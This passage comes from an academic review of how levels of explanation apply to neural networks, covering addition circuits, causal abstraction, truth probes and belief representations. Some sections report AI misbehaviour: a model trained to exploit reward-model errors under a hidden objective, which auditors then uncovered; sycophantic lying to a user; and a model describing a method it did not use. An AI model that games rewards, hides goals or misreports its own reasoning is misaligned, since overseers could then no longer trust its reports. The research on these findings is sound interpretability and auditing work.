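and the model will tend to answer 30. These numbers are invented, but the effect was large in GPT-4. According to Ku and colleagues' account of the results, its accuracy at counting letters was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher was 51% when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. In another task, models had to swap each "a" or "the" with a neighbouring word. *Embers of Autoregression* reports that what mattered most was whether the output was grammatical, as one would expect if the effect comes from training a model to produce likely text.

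The prediction also assumes that the model's algorithm counts imperfectly. A model that counted perfectly would rule out 30 and answer 29, even if it preferred common numbers. A perfect predictor of correctly labelled lists would also answer 29. The objective therefore helps to explain which mistakes a model makes, but the limits of its processing must explain why it makes any.

Reasoning models provide a harder test, because their developers also train them to work through problems before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks. For example, it scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% on ordinary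 acronyms, but used far more tokens for the rare version. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by starting every word with "i", the model did better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

So training for reasoning weakened the effect without removing it. But o1-preview dates from September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how large the effect is in today's much stronger models.

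Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured such preferences more directly. Taking logarithms turns the odds calculation into a sum:

y = u + δ + noise

Here y is the log of the odds a model gives to one answer over another, δ is the evidence in the prompt, and u is the model's standing preference. The researchers gave three small Gemma and Llama models random letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted the alphabet. Random letters contain no evidence, so δ is zero, and a model with no preference would give each of the 26 shifts a probability of about 4%. All three models had clear preferences, which differed from model to model.

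All three were trained to predict text, so their differences must come from something other than the objective, such as the training data or the architecture. Cheng and colleagues also stress that u summarizes a model's behaviour and need not be stored inside it.

### Is the objective the function a model computes?

A training objective scores a network's outputs, and networks that compute different functions can get similar scores. Li and Webb's small transformers, for example, were trained on the same kind of objective, but only some still followed the rule when the test reversed the words' usual roles.

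*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a related argument about research on reading. Surprisal is −ln p for a word in its context, the same quantity as the training loss, and psychologists use it to predict how hard the word is to process. Some psychologists take the values from whichever language model best fits their human data. The paper argues that they are choosing a particular algorithm without knowing what it encodes, so the values do not supply a theory at Marr's computational level.

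Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to equate the training objective with the function a model computes. After learning to predict text, most current models are trained further with rewards for replies people prefer or for correct answers. The probability a model assigns to a reply is then no longer just an estimate of how often such text occurs. McCoy and colleagues respond that an analysis must consider every kind of optimization a system has undergone. They argue that o1 improved because it was trained for reasoning, and that it remains sensitive to probability because it was also trained to predict the next token. This is plausible, but an analyst who can appeal to either objective can explain almost any result afterwards. To test the explanation, the analyst would have to say in advance how much each objective should matter for a given task.

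He and colleagues compare the objective to evolution. Scientists study vision and memory as separate abilities, even though in one sense the brain's only objective is to produce more offspring. By the same reasoning, a description of a language model that counts letters must mention counting, because the answer 30 is wrong only relative to that task. Griffiths and colleagues add that training data consists largely of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics, and that approximating these systems partly explains a model's behaviour.

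The objective thus belongs more naturally to the level of learning that Poggio later added to Marr's scheme. It helps to explain why a network acquired an ability, whereas Marr's computational level covers what the ability is and why it suits the task. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and much is still unknown about how and why training forms them.

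## What shows that a network carries out a particular algorithm?

A network's correct answers are weak evidence about its algorithm, because a stroke-adding machine and a table of stored sums can give the same answers. Researchers who think a trained network uses a particular algorithm therefore need evidence from inside the network. Addition has become a standard test case for such claims.

### Adding on a circle

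Addition modulo n keeps only the remainder after division by n. On a clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It quickly got those pairs right but failed on the others, which suggests it had memorized the answers to the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too.

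Nanda and colleagues concluded that the final network placed numbers on a circle and added their angles. It did this at several frequencies k, with w = 2πk/n:

1. Turn a and b into the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
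3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up the scores from all the frequencies and choose the highest.

For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2. At k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The first formula gives (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.222, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the position of 2. At k = 2, the numbers come in a different order round the circle, so the wrong answers that score well are different from those at k = 1.

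| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The network used five frequencies for 113 numbers. With that many numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 at k = 1, so a single frequency would leave the correct answer almost no lead.

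Nanda and colleagues found that scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These removal experiments are the best evidence because they show that the network depended on these waves rather than merely containing them. They don't show how it combined the two angles, and a rival explanation of that step soon appeared.

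### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 59. Both kinds arranged the numbers in circles, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) traces through seven studies of modular addition. The ordinary transformer seemed to use the Clock, but when the researchers held attention constant, the transformer seemed to use a method they called the Pizza.

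The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum modulo n have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify the line. In the example with seven numbers, the midpoint of 3 and 6 is at 231.4°, close to the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 51.4°, on the circle itself. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the line for the answer 2.

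The two methods predict different scores. The Pizza's are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

At k = 1, the Pizza formula gives the correct answer a score of 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, whereas the Clock formula gives it 1 both times. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network's scores also depended strongly on a − b. When they restricted the network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, so a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit fairly well.

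### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem gives a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues proposed that each unit instead responds to a group of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency.

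The table of scores for 3 + 6 shows how this can work. At k = 1, the best answers are 2 and its neighbours 1 and 3. At k = 2, they are 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both groups.

The theory behind this general template implied that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of n, a prediction that could have failed even for networks that add correctly. It held in most of the networks. The exception was the simplest kind, which had one hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs, and used every available frequency.

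In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers examined 703 trained networks, as well as the original Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both original networks, the first-layer units formed the flat disc expected of the Pizza. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". However, the disc describes an intermediate stage of the computation, and Zhong and colleagues had measured a large difference in how much the two networks' final scores depended on a − b.

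| What someone compares | Are the two networks the same? |
|---|---|
| Function | Yes, both add modulo 59 |
| Abstract template | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Intermediate steps | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; almost, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Individual weights | No |

Whether the networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on what counts as a step. The Clock and the Pizza differ if multiplying two activations is a step, because the Pizza needs only an absolute value, but they are the same if the step is "use one frequency to narrow down the answer". Pylyshyn's strong equivalence also depends on what counts as a step, which he wanted the functional architecture to determine.

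### Swapping one value

Causal abstraction provides a test for other tasks, including those with no known formula. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a simple causal model, a set of variables and rules for computing each one from others. The model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

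Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed model computes S = a + b and then S + c. To test it, the researchers choose a base input and a source input:

- Base (1, 2, 3): S is 3 and the output is 6.
- Source (4, 5, 6): S is 9 and the output is 15.

In the model, researchers run the base input but replace S with its value from the source. S becomes 9, c is still 3, and the output changes from 6 to 12. They then do the same to the network, using an interchange intervention: they record the activations at a location L while the network processes the source, insert them at L while it processes the base, and let it finish. If L holds a + b and the network uses it as the model does, the network should also output 12. Yang and colleagues used the same technique when they copied activations between prompts in Llama3-70B.

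One such result is weak evidence. The table lists the outputs to expect for this source and for (4, 7, 9) if L holds something else.

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

With the first source, an output of 12 shows only that L holds the sum of two numbers, not which two. The second source distinguishes all eight possibilities.

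Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of pairs for which the network gives the output the model predicts. They have to compare this score with the score an irrelevant location would get. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, base and source will have the same a + b about 6.7% of the time, and in those cases the network will match the model even if L does nothing. In a task with yes-or-no answers, an irrelevant location can score near 50%.

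Scores between this minimum and 100% are common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and compared causal models of the network in which it had summed none of the numbers, a particular pair or all three. The study used this task to show the difficulties that arise when a causal model is only partly faithful to a network.

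Interchange interventions have an advantage over probes, which are small models that researchers train to read information from activations, because they test whether that information affects the output. A probe may find a + b in a place that has no such effect.

### When the mapping does the work

A network may spread S over many units, so researchers often have to search for it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which learns a new set of axes for the activations and swaps values along some of them. This change of axes is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear mapping, and researchers have evidence that networks encode some information in more complicated ways.

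In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task. Their main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that produces it. The mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, as with Searle's wall, by working out the inputs from the activations, calculating the algorithm's answer, and choosing activations that make the network give that answer.

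They also trained such mappings on language models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which two friends find a mango and one gives it to the other. The proposed algorithm keeps track of the order in which the names appear. A flexible mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to that only in a fully trained model.

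This objection is decisive against using high scores from unrestricted mappings as evidence, but weaker against the method in general, because the theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues point out that such a mapping could be an extreme case of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Researchers can therefore test a mapping on new inputs and check whether the same search on an untrained network produces an equally high score.

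Restricting the search to linear mappings is the obvious remedy, but it isn't enough. Suppose a network adds all three numbers in one step and stores the total in a unit h₁ = a + b + c, which supplies the output. Another unit, h₂ = a + b − c, has no outgoing connections. A linear mapping can still find S and c:

S = (h₁ + h₂)/2, c = (h₁ − h₂)/2

For the base (1, 2, 3), h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 0, which gives S = 3 and c = 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), h₁ is 15 and h₂ is 3, which gives S = 9 and c = 6. Swapping in S = 9 and keeping c = 3 makes h₁ equal to 12, so the network outputs 12. The output matches the model's prediction for every pair, so the model scores 100%, although the network never uses a + b as a separate step.

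Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call a false match of this kind a parasite feature. It links a direction that carries information about the input to another that controls the output, though the network doesn't connect them. Using linear mappings, they found parasite features in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

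Researchers could run two further checks on the made-up network. Deleting h₂ would not change any of its ordinary answers, which shows that the supposed S depends on an unused part. And if the researchers could swap only whole units, they would get 15 from h₁ and 6 from h₂, but never 12. However, allowing only whole-unit swaps would also rule out any real variable that a network spreads over several units.

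### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can pass even strict tests. The function XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

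"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. The paper also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that might carry them out. This search produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

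These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could contain two copies of one algorithm. In Marr's terms, such explanations differ only in implementation. The finding that two different algorithms both passed the interchange intervention test is more serious, because the test is supposed to distinguish them.

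One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics make identical predictions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had similarly defended distributed alignment search against an earlier charge that it produces illusions. The reply is reasonable for someone who wants to change a network's behaviour, but anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that the network carries out one algorithm and not the other.

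Keeping that claim requires stricter criteria. In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and that researchers should justify leaving out any component by showing its effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) adds that matching outputs under intervention doesn't establish where a network represents each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stronger relation, assigns each variable a separate block of the network.

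Accuracy can't be the only criterion. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the network, and the XOR results show that several candidates may still be both simple and accurate.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

A large language model also has a way of describing its own method. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, which included an analysis of how it adds 36 and 59. They traced the features that contributed to the answer, 95, and found two main routes running in parallel:

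- A rough route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produced "the sum is near 92".
- A precise route combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced "the sum ends in 5".

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough route can be off by several units without affecting the answer. The precise route adds modulo 10, and the model had in effect memorized the addition table for single digits.

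When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the same features had produced the 95 in that conversation too. According to Anthropic, the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data. Like the reports of people thinking aloud, the model's account can't establish which algorithm it uses.

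The researchers tested one of these features in a different setting, where the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year, 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, but it doesn't test the whole proposed algorithm. The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't detect when features affect the output by changing where attention heads attend.

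Follow-up work has found similar parts in another model. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found individual neurons that tracked the last digit and the tens digit of the answer, and one that tracked whether the sum was odd or even. These neurons contributed to the model's output, so the earlier result does not depend on one model or one way of extracting features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition, so a model does not necessarily use a Clock for a problem about cycles.

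*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that when 2025 models added longer numbers, many of their errors came from misaligned digits or from "close carries", where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. Together these made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. A model that estimates whether to carry would be expected to make close-carry errors, but error patterns alone can't confirm that these models work this way. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used probes on Qwen3-4B and found that information about each column's sum and about the carry from the previous column became clear at about the same stage. The probes show that the carry is present, but not that the model uses it. If it does, replacing a carry of 0 with a carry of 1 from another problem should raise the next digit by one.

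## Can a network be described by what it knows and wants?

A researcher could know every step Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to add 36 and 59 without knowing whether the model believes its answer or what it is trying to achieve by giving it. Newell's knowledge level and Pylyshyn's semantic level cover a system's beliefs and goals, but both men relied mainly on behaviour as evidence of them. In a neural network, researchers can also look for beliefs and goals in the activations.

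### Logging a system's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposed a research programme to find the propositional attitudes of AI systems. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, towards a claim that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. Finding concepts in a network is not enough to reveal its attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters too, because believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from wanting one.

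Chalmers aims to produce a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In a simple example, a chess program has the goal of winning and assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Newell's principle of rationality would connect these entries. Chalmers relies on a similar principle, that a system will do what it believes will fulfil its desires. He thinks following this principle is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires.

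A complete log could be infinite, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes active at the time, or the most important ones.

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out from them what Karl believes and wants. Donald Davidson had posed the problem with only behaviour as evidence, which is closer to the position of Newell's observer. Researchers have something like Lewis's complete evidence for a network, though nobody has it for a person. They still need a theory of how beliefs and desires depend on those facts. Most theories appeal either to what a state correlates with (information) or to the effects it has (use). A unit might represent cats because pictures of cats activate it, or because activating it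 makes the system talk about cats.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Which layers matter for recalling a given fact | It covers one fact at a time, and the results depend on wording. |
| Probes | Whether the network encodes a chosen proposition as true | Researchers need to know the truth beforehand. |
| Sparse autoencoders | Concepts that nobody chose in advance | A list of active concepts is not a proposition. |
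| Written reasoning | Whole propositions, sometimes including goals | It can misreport or omit the steps that produced the answer. |

Chalmers illustrates causal tracing with a study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answered "Paris", then restored activations one layer at a time to see which brought the answer back. Editing the layer they identified made the model place the tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had acquired a new belief. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "Eiffel Tower", so the change was much narrower than a change of belief would be in a person.

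None of the methods is good at finding goals. Researchers training a probe for the position of a piece in a board game can check the board, but they have no comparable record of what a model wants. Written reasoning may include a stated goal, but the statement may be false.

Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than one based on beliefs and goals, but he argues that the algorithmic explanation may still miss generalizations and leave out the system's reasons. Pylyshyn had made the same argument about people, but Chalmers cites neither him nor Newell.

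### When is an internal state a belief?

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, pointed out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and might not care about them. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, a reason that has less force for models that carry out long tasks. They proposed looking inside the model for a state that meets four conditions, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

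- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state is mostly true, at least on subjects the model should know about.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent with one another and do not change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to determine its output.

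The use condition is the closest to Newell's requirement that knowledge guide action. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends a newspaper, they have evidence that the state was guiding its advice. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a belief's effects also depend on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker, though the two will say different things. Under Newell's principle, too, predicting an action requires both knowledge and goals.

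Coherence partly resembles Newell's assumption that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, although Herrmann and Levinstein expect a model to fall short of perfect consistency. The other two conditions depart from Newell, who allowed an agent's knowledge to be false and did not require a system to encode everything it knows in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition, because without it researchers could not read a model's beliefs about new subjects. They too do not cite Newell or Pylyshyn, so they do not make these comparisons themselves.

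### A direction for truth

The most direct attempts to find beliefs in networks use truth probes. A typical probe takes the activation vector h for a statement and calculates

p(true) = σ(w · h)

where σ turns any number into a probability and training chooses w, the "truth direction". In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes, which were more complex than this, classified simple factual statements with high accuracy. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, their accuracy on a set of common facts then fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

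Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) later traced this kind of failure through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, training a separate probe at each layer. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored about 0 on negated statements, almost always ranking the false ones above the true ones. We would expect this if those layers represent whether the city and country belong together without taking the "not" into account. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negation well.

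The probes did much worse when judging a statement took several steps. In one task, the model received claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task reached 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Newell might say the model has the knowledge but lacks access to it. But Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's answers, and the truth may have been present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

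Researchers disagree about how far truth directions generalize. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to detect whether a model's own answer was correct. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 is identical, 0 is perpendicular), and probes trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported broader generalization. In capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on question answering. The paper did not test whether the models used these directions.

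Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offered a way to reconcile such results. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, worked well on the others. But they failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who had a PhD and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so a general direction may still exist even though the narrower probes failed.

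The general direction has a more serious problem. When Ying and colleagues added directions for particular kinds of truth to the model's activations, the model became more confident in correct answers, but adding the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The direction that best meets the uniformity condition therefore seems to fail the use condition, which is a strong reason not to call it the model's belief. This is evidence only against a single internal marker for truth, though, and a model could use several narrower markers and still have knowledge in Newell's sense.

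### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A system may also perform a task very well without the knowledge an observer would naturally credit it with. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even for solar systems it had not seen.

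The researchers then trained the model further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for a formula that matched the model's answers. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and one of the masses. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

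In Newell's account, knowledge is not tied to one goal, so an agent that knew the law of gravitation should be able to use it to calculate forces as well as positions. The orbit model's skill did not transfer from positions to forces. However, the extra training changed the model's weights, so the experiment measures what the model readily learns next, which is only indirect evidence of what it already knew.

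The result also depended on how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noted that the original model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which tokens were close together in space. They gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each could see. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law over a short time step Δt, using

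next ≈ 2 × current − previous − GM(Δt)² × current/r³

A planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step of Δt = 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

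When a transformer's context held only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999). When the context held 100, a probe for force reached only about 0.9, but probes for the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse reached about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions.

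At Pylyshyn's semantic level, these two networks would differ in what they represent, even though they perform the same task. But every orbit in this dataset had the same central mass, so neither network could have learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which show that a network encodes force but not that it could apply the law to a new problem.

### Searching for a planted goal

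Goals are harder to study than beliefs because researchers rarely know which goals a model has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this difficulty by giving a model a goal themselves. They trained a language model on documents describing errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. One such error was favouring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these errors.

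The model went on to exploit errors that had been described to it but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is better evidence of a goal than the trained behaviour, because we would not expect it from separate habits. As with Dietterich's Garfield, the useful evidence is behaviour in a new situation.

Four teams who did not know about the goal then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and studies of the model's behaviour all helped, so the result does not show that anyone can read a goal from activations alone. Researchers had also described this goal in many training documents, and a goal that arose unintentionally might leave fewer clues.

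### What is a network's functional architecture?

Pylyshyn separated what a system believes from the fixed operations it uses to process those beliefs. It is not obvious where to draw this line in a transformer. The attention operation is one candidate for a fixed operation, because it performs the same arithmetic whatever the prompt says. But models that have learned quite different things share it, so it explains little about why two models add numbers differently.

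The weights are another candidate for the architecture, since they normally stay fixed while a model is in use. But they also store much of the model's knowledge. Chalmers places a network's standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgments in its activations. If all the weights were architecture, a model's belief that Paris is the capital of France would be part of its fixed mechanism.

The most informative candidates for the architecture are operations that a network has learned, such as the induction procedure or the addition of last digits. Pylyshyn allowed the architecture to change as a person grows up or after long practice, so an operation can be learned in training and still be fixed during a conversation. His penetrability test could help determine whether a learned operation is fixed in this sense.

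### Do instructions change what a component does?

No published study seems to apply Pylyshyn's criterion explicitly to a component of a trained network. Recent papers about networks tend to cite Newell and Pylyshyn for other ideas. For example, Keller and Eisenmann cite Newell on physical symbol systems, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) concerns how thoughts combine. The closest experiments study truth directions.

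Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested something close to Pylyshyn's requirement of logical coherence. They gave models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a claim, such as "The children are wet". A probe's estimate that the claim is true should rise after the premise but stay the same after an unrelated sentence or random characters. The probes generally responded to the premises, but irrelevant text often affected them too. Shifting the internal state for the premise along the truth direction also influenced the model's assessment of the claim, which suggests the model uses this direction when drawing inferences.

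Instructions can even reverse a truth direction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. False answers to new science questions then scored as more factual than true ones. The direction may therefore have tracked which answer the situation called for. The researchers then trained a probe that worked both with and without the opposite-day prompt. When they replayed a conversation about AI consciousness, the probe's scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed, while those for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

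The change was limited to relevant questions, as Pylyshyn's test requires, but this does not establish that the model changed its mind. Lampinen and colleagues think it may have been playing a role that the conversation suggested. A story clearly labelled as science fiction had a much weaker effect. These experiments also measured the result of the model's processing, so they do not show which component the conversation affected.

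A proper test would need a component whose function researchers already understand, and a prediction made in advance. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5 would be a good starting point. If researchers told the model to read every 9 as an 8, the last digit of 36 + 59 should be 4. If the model answered correctly, the instruction could have acted in any of three places.

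| What the adding component receives | What it produces | Where the instruction acted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | A sum ending in 4 | Before the component |
| 6 and 9 | A sum ending in 4 | Within the component |
| 6 and 9 | A sum ending in 5, which later steps correct | After the component |

The adding component itself is cognitively penetrable only in the middle row. The other two rows resemble Pylyshyn's account of early vision, in which thought acts only before or after early vision does its processing.

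The component's weights are the same in all three rows, so researchers would have to test whether it still turns the same digits into the same sum. To do that, they would have to know what the activations stand for. Interchange interventions on ordinary sums could establish this, but researchers would have to repeat them after the instruction, because Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a direction's meaning can change with the conversation. They would also need to try an irrelevant instruction of the same length. If that altered the sum too, the effect would be more like fear speeding up the heart than like a belief leading to a conclusion.
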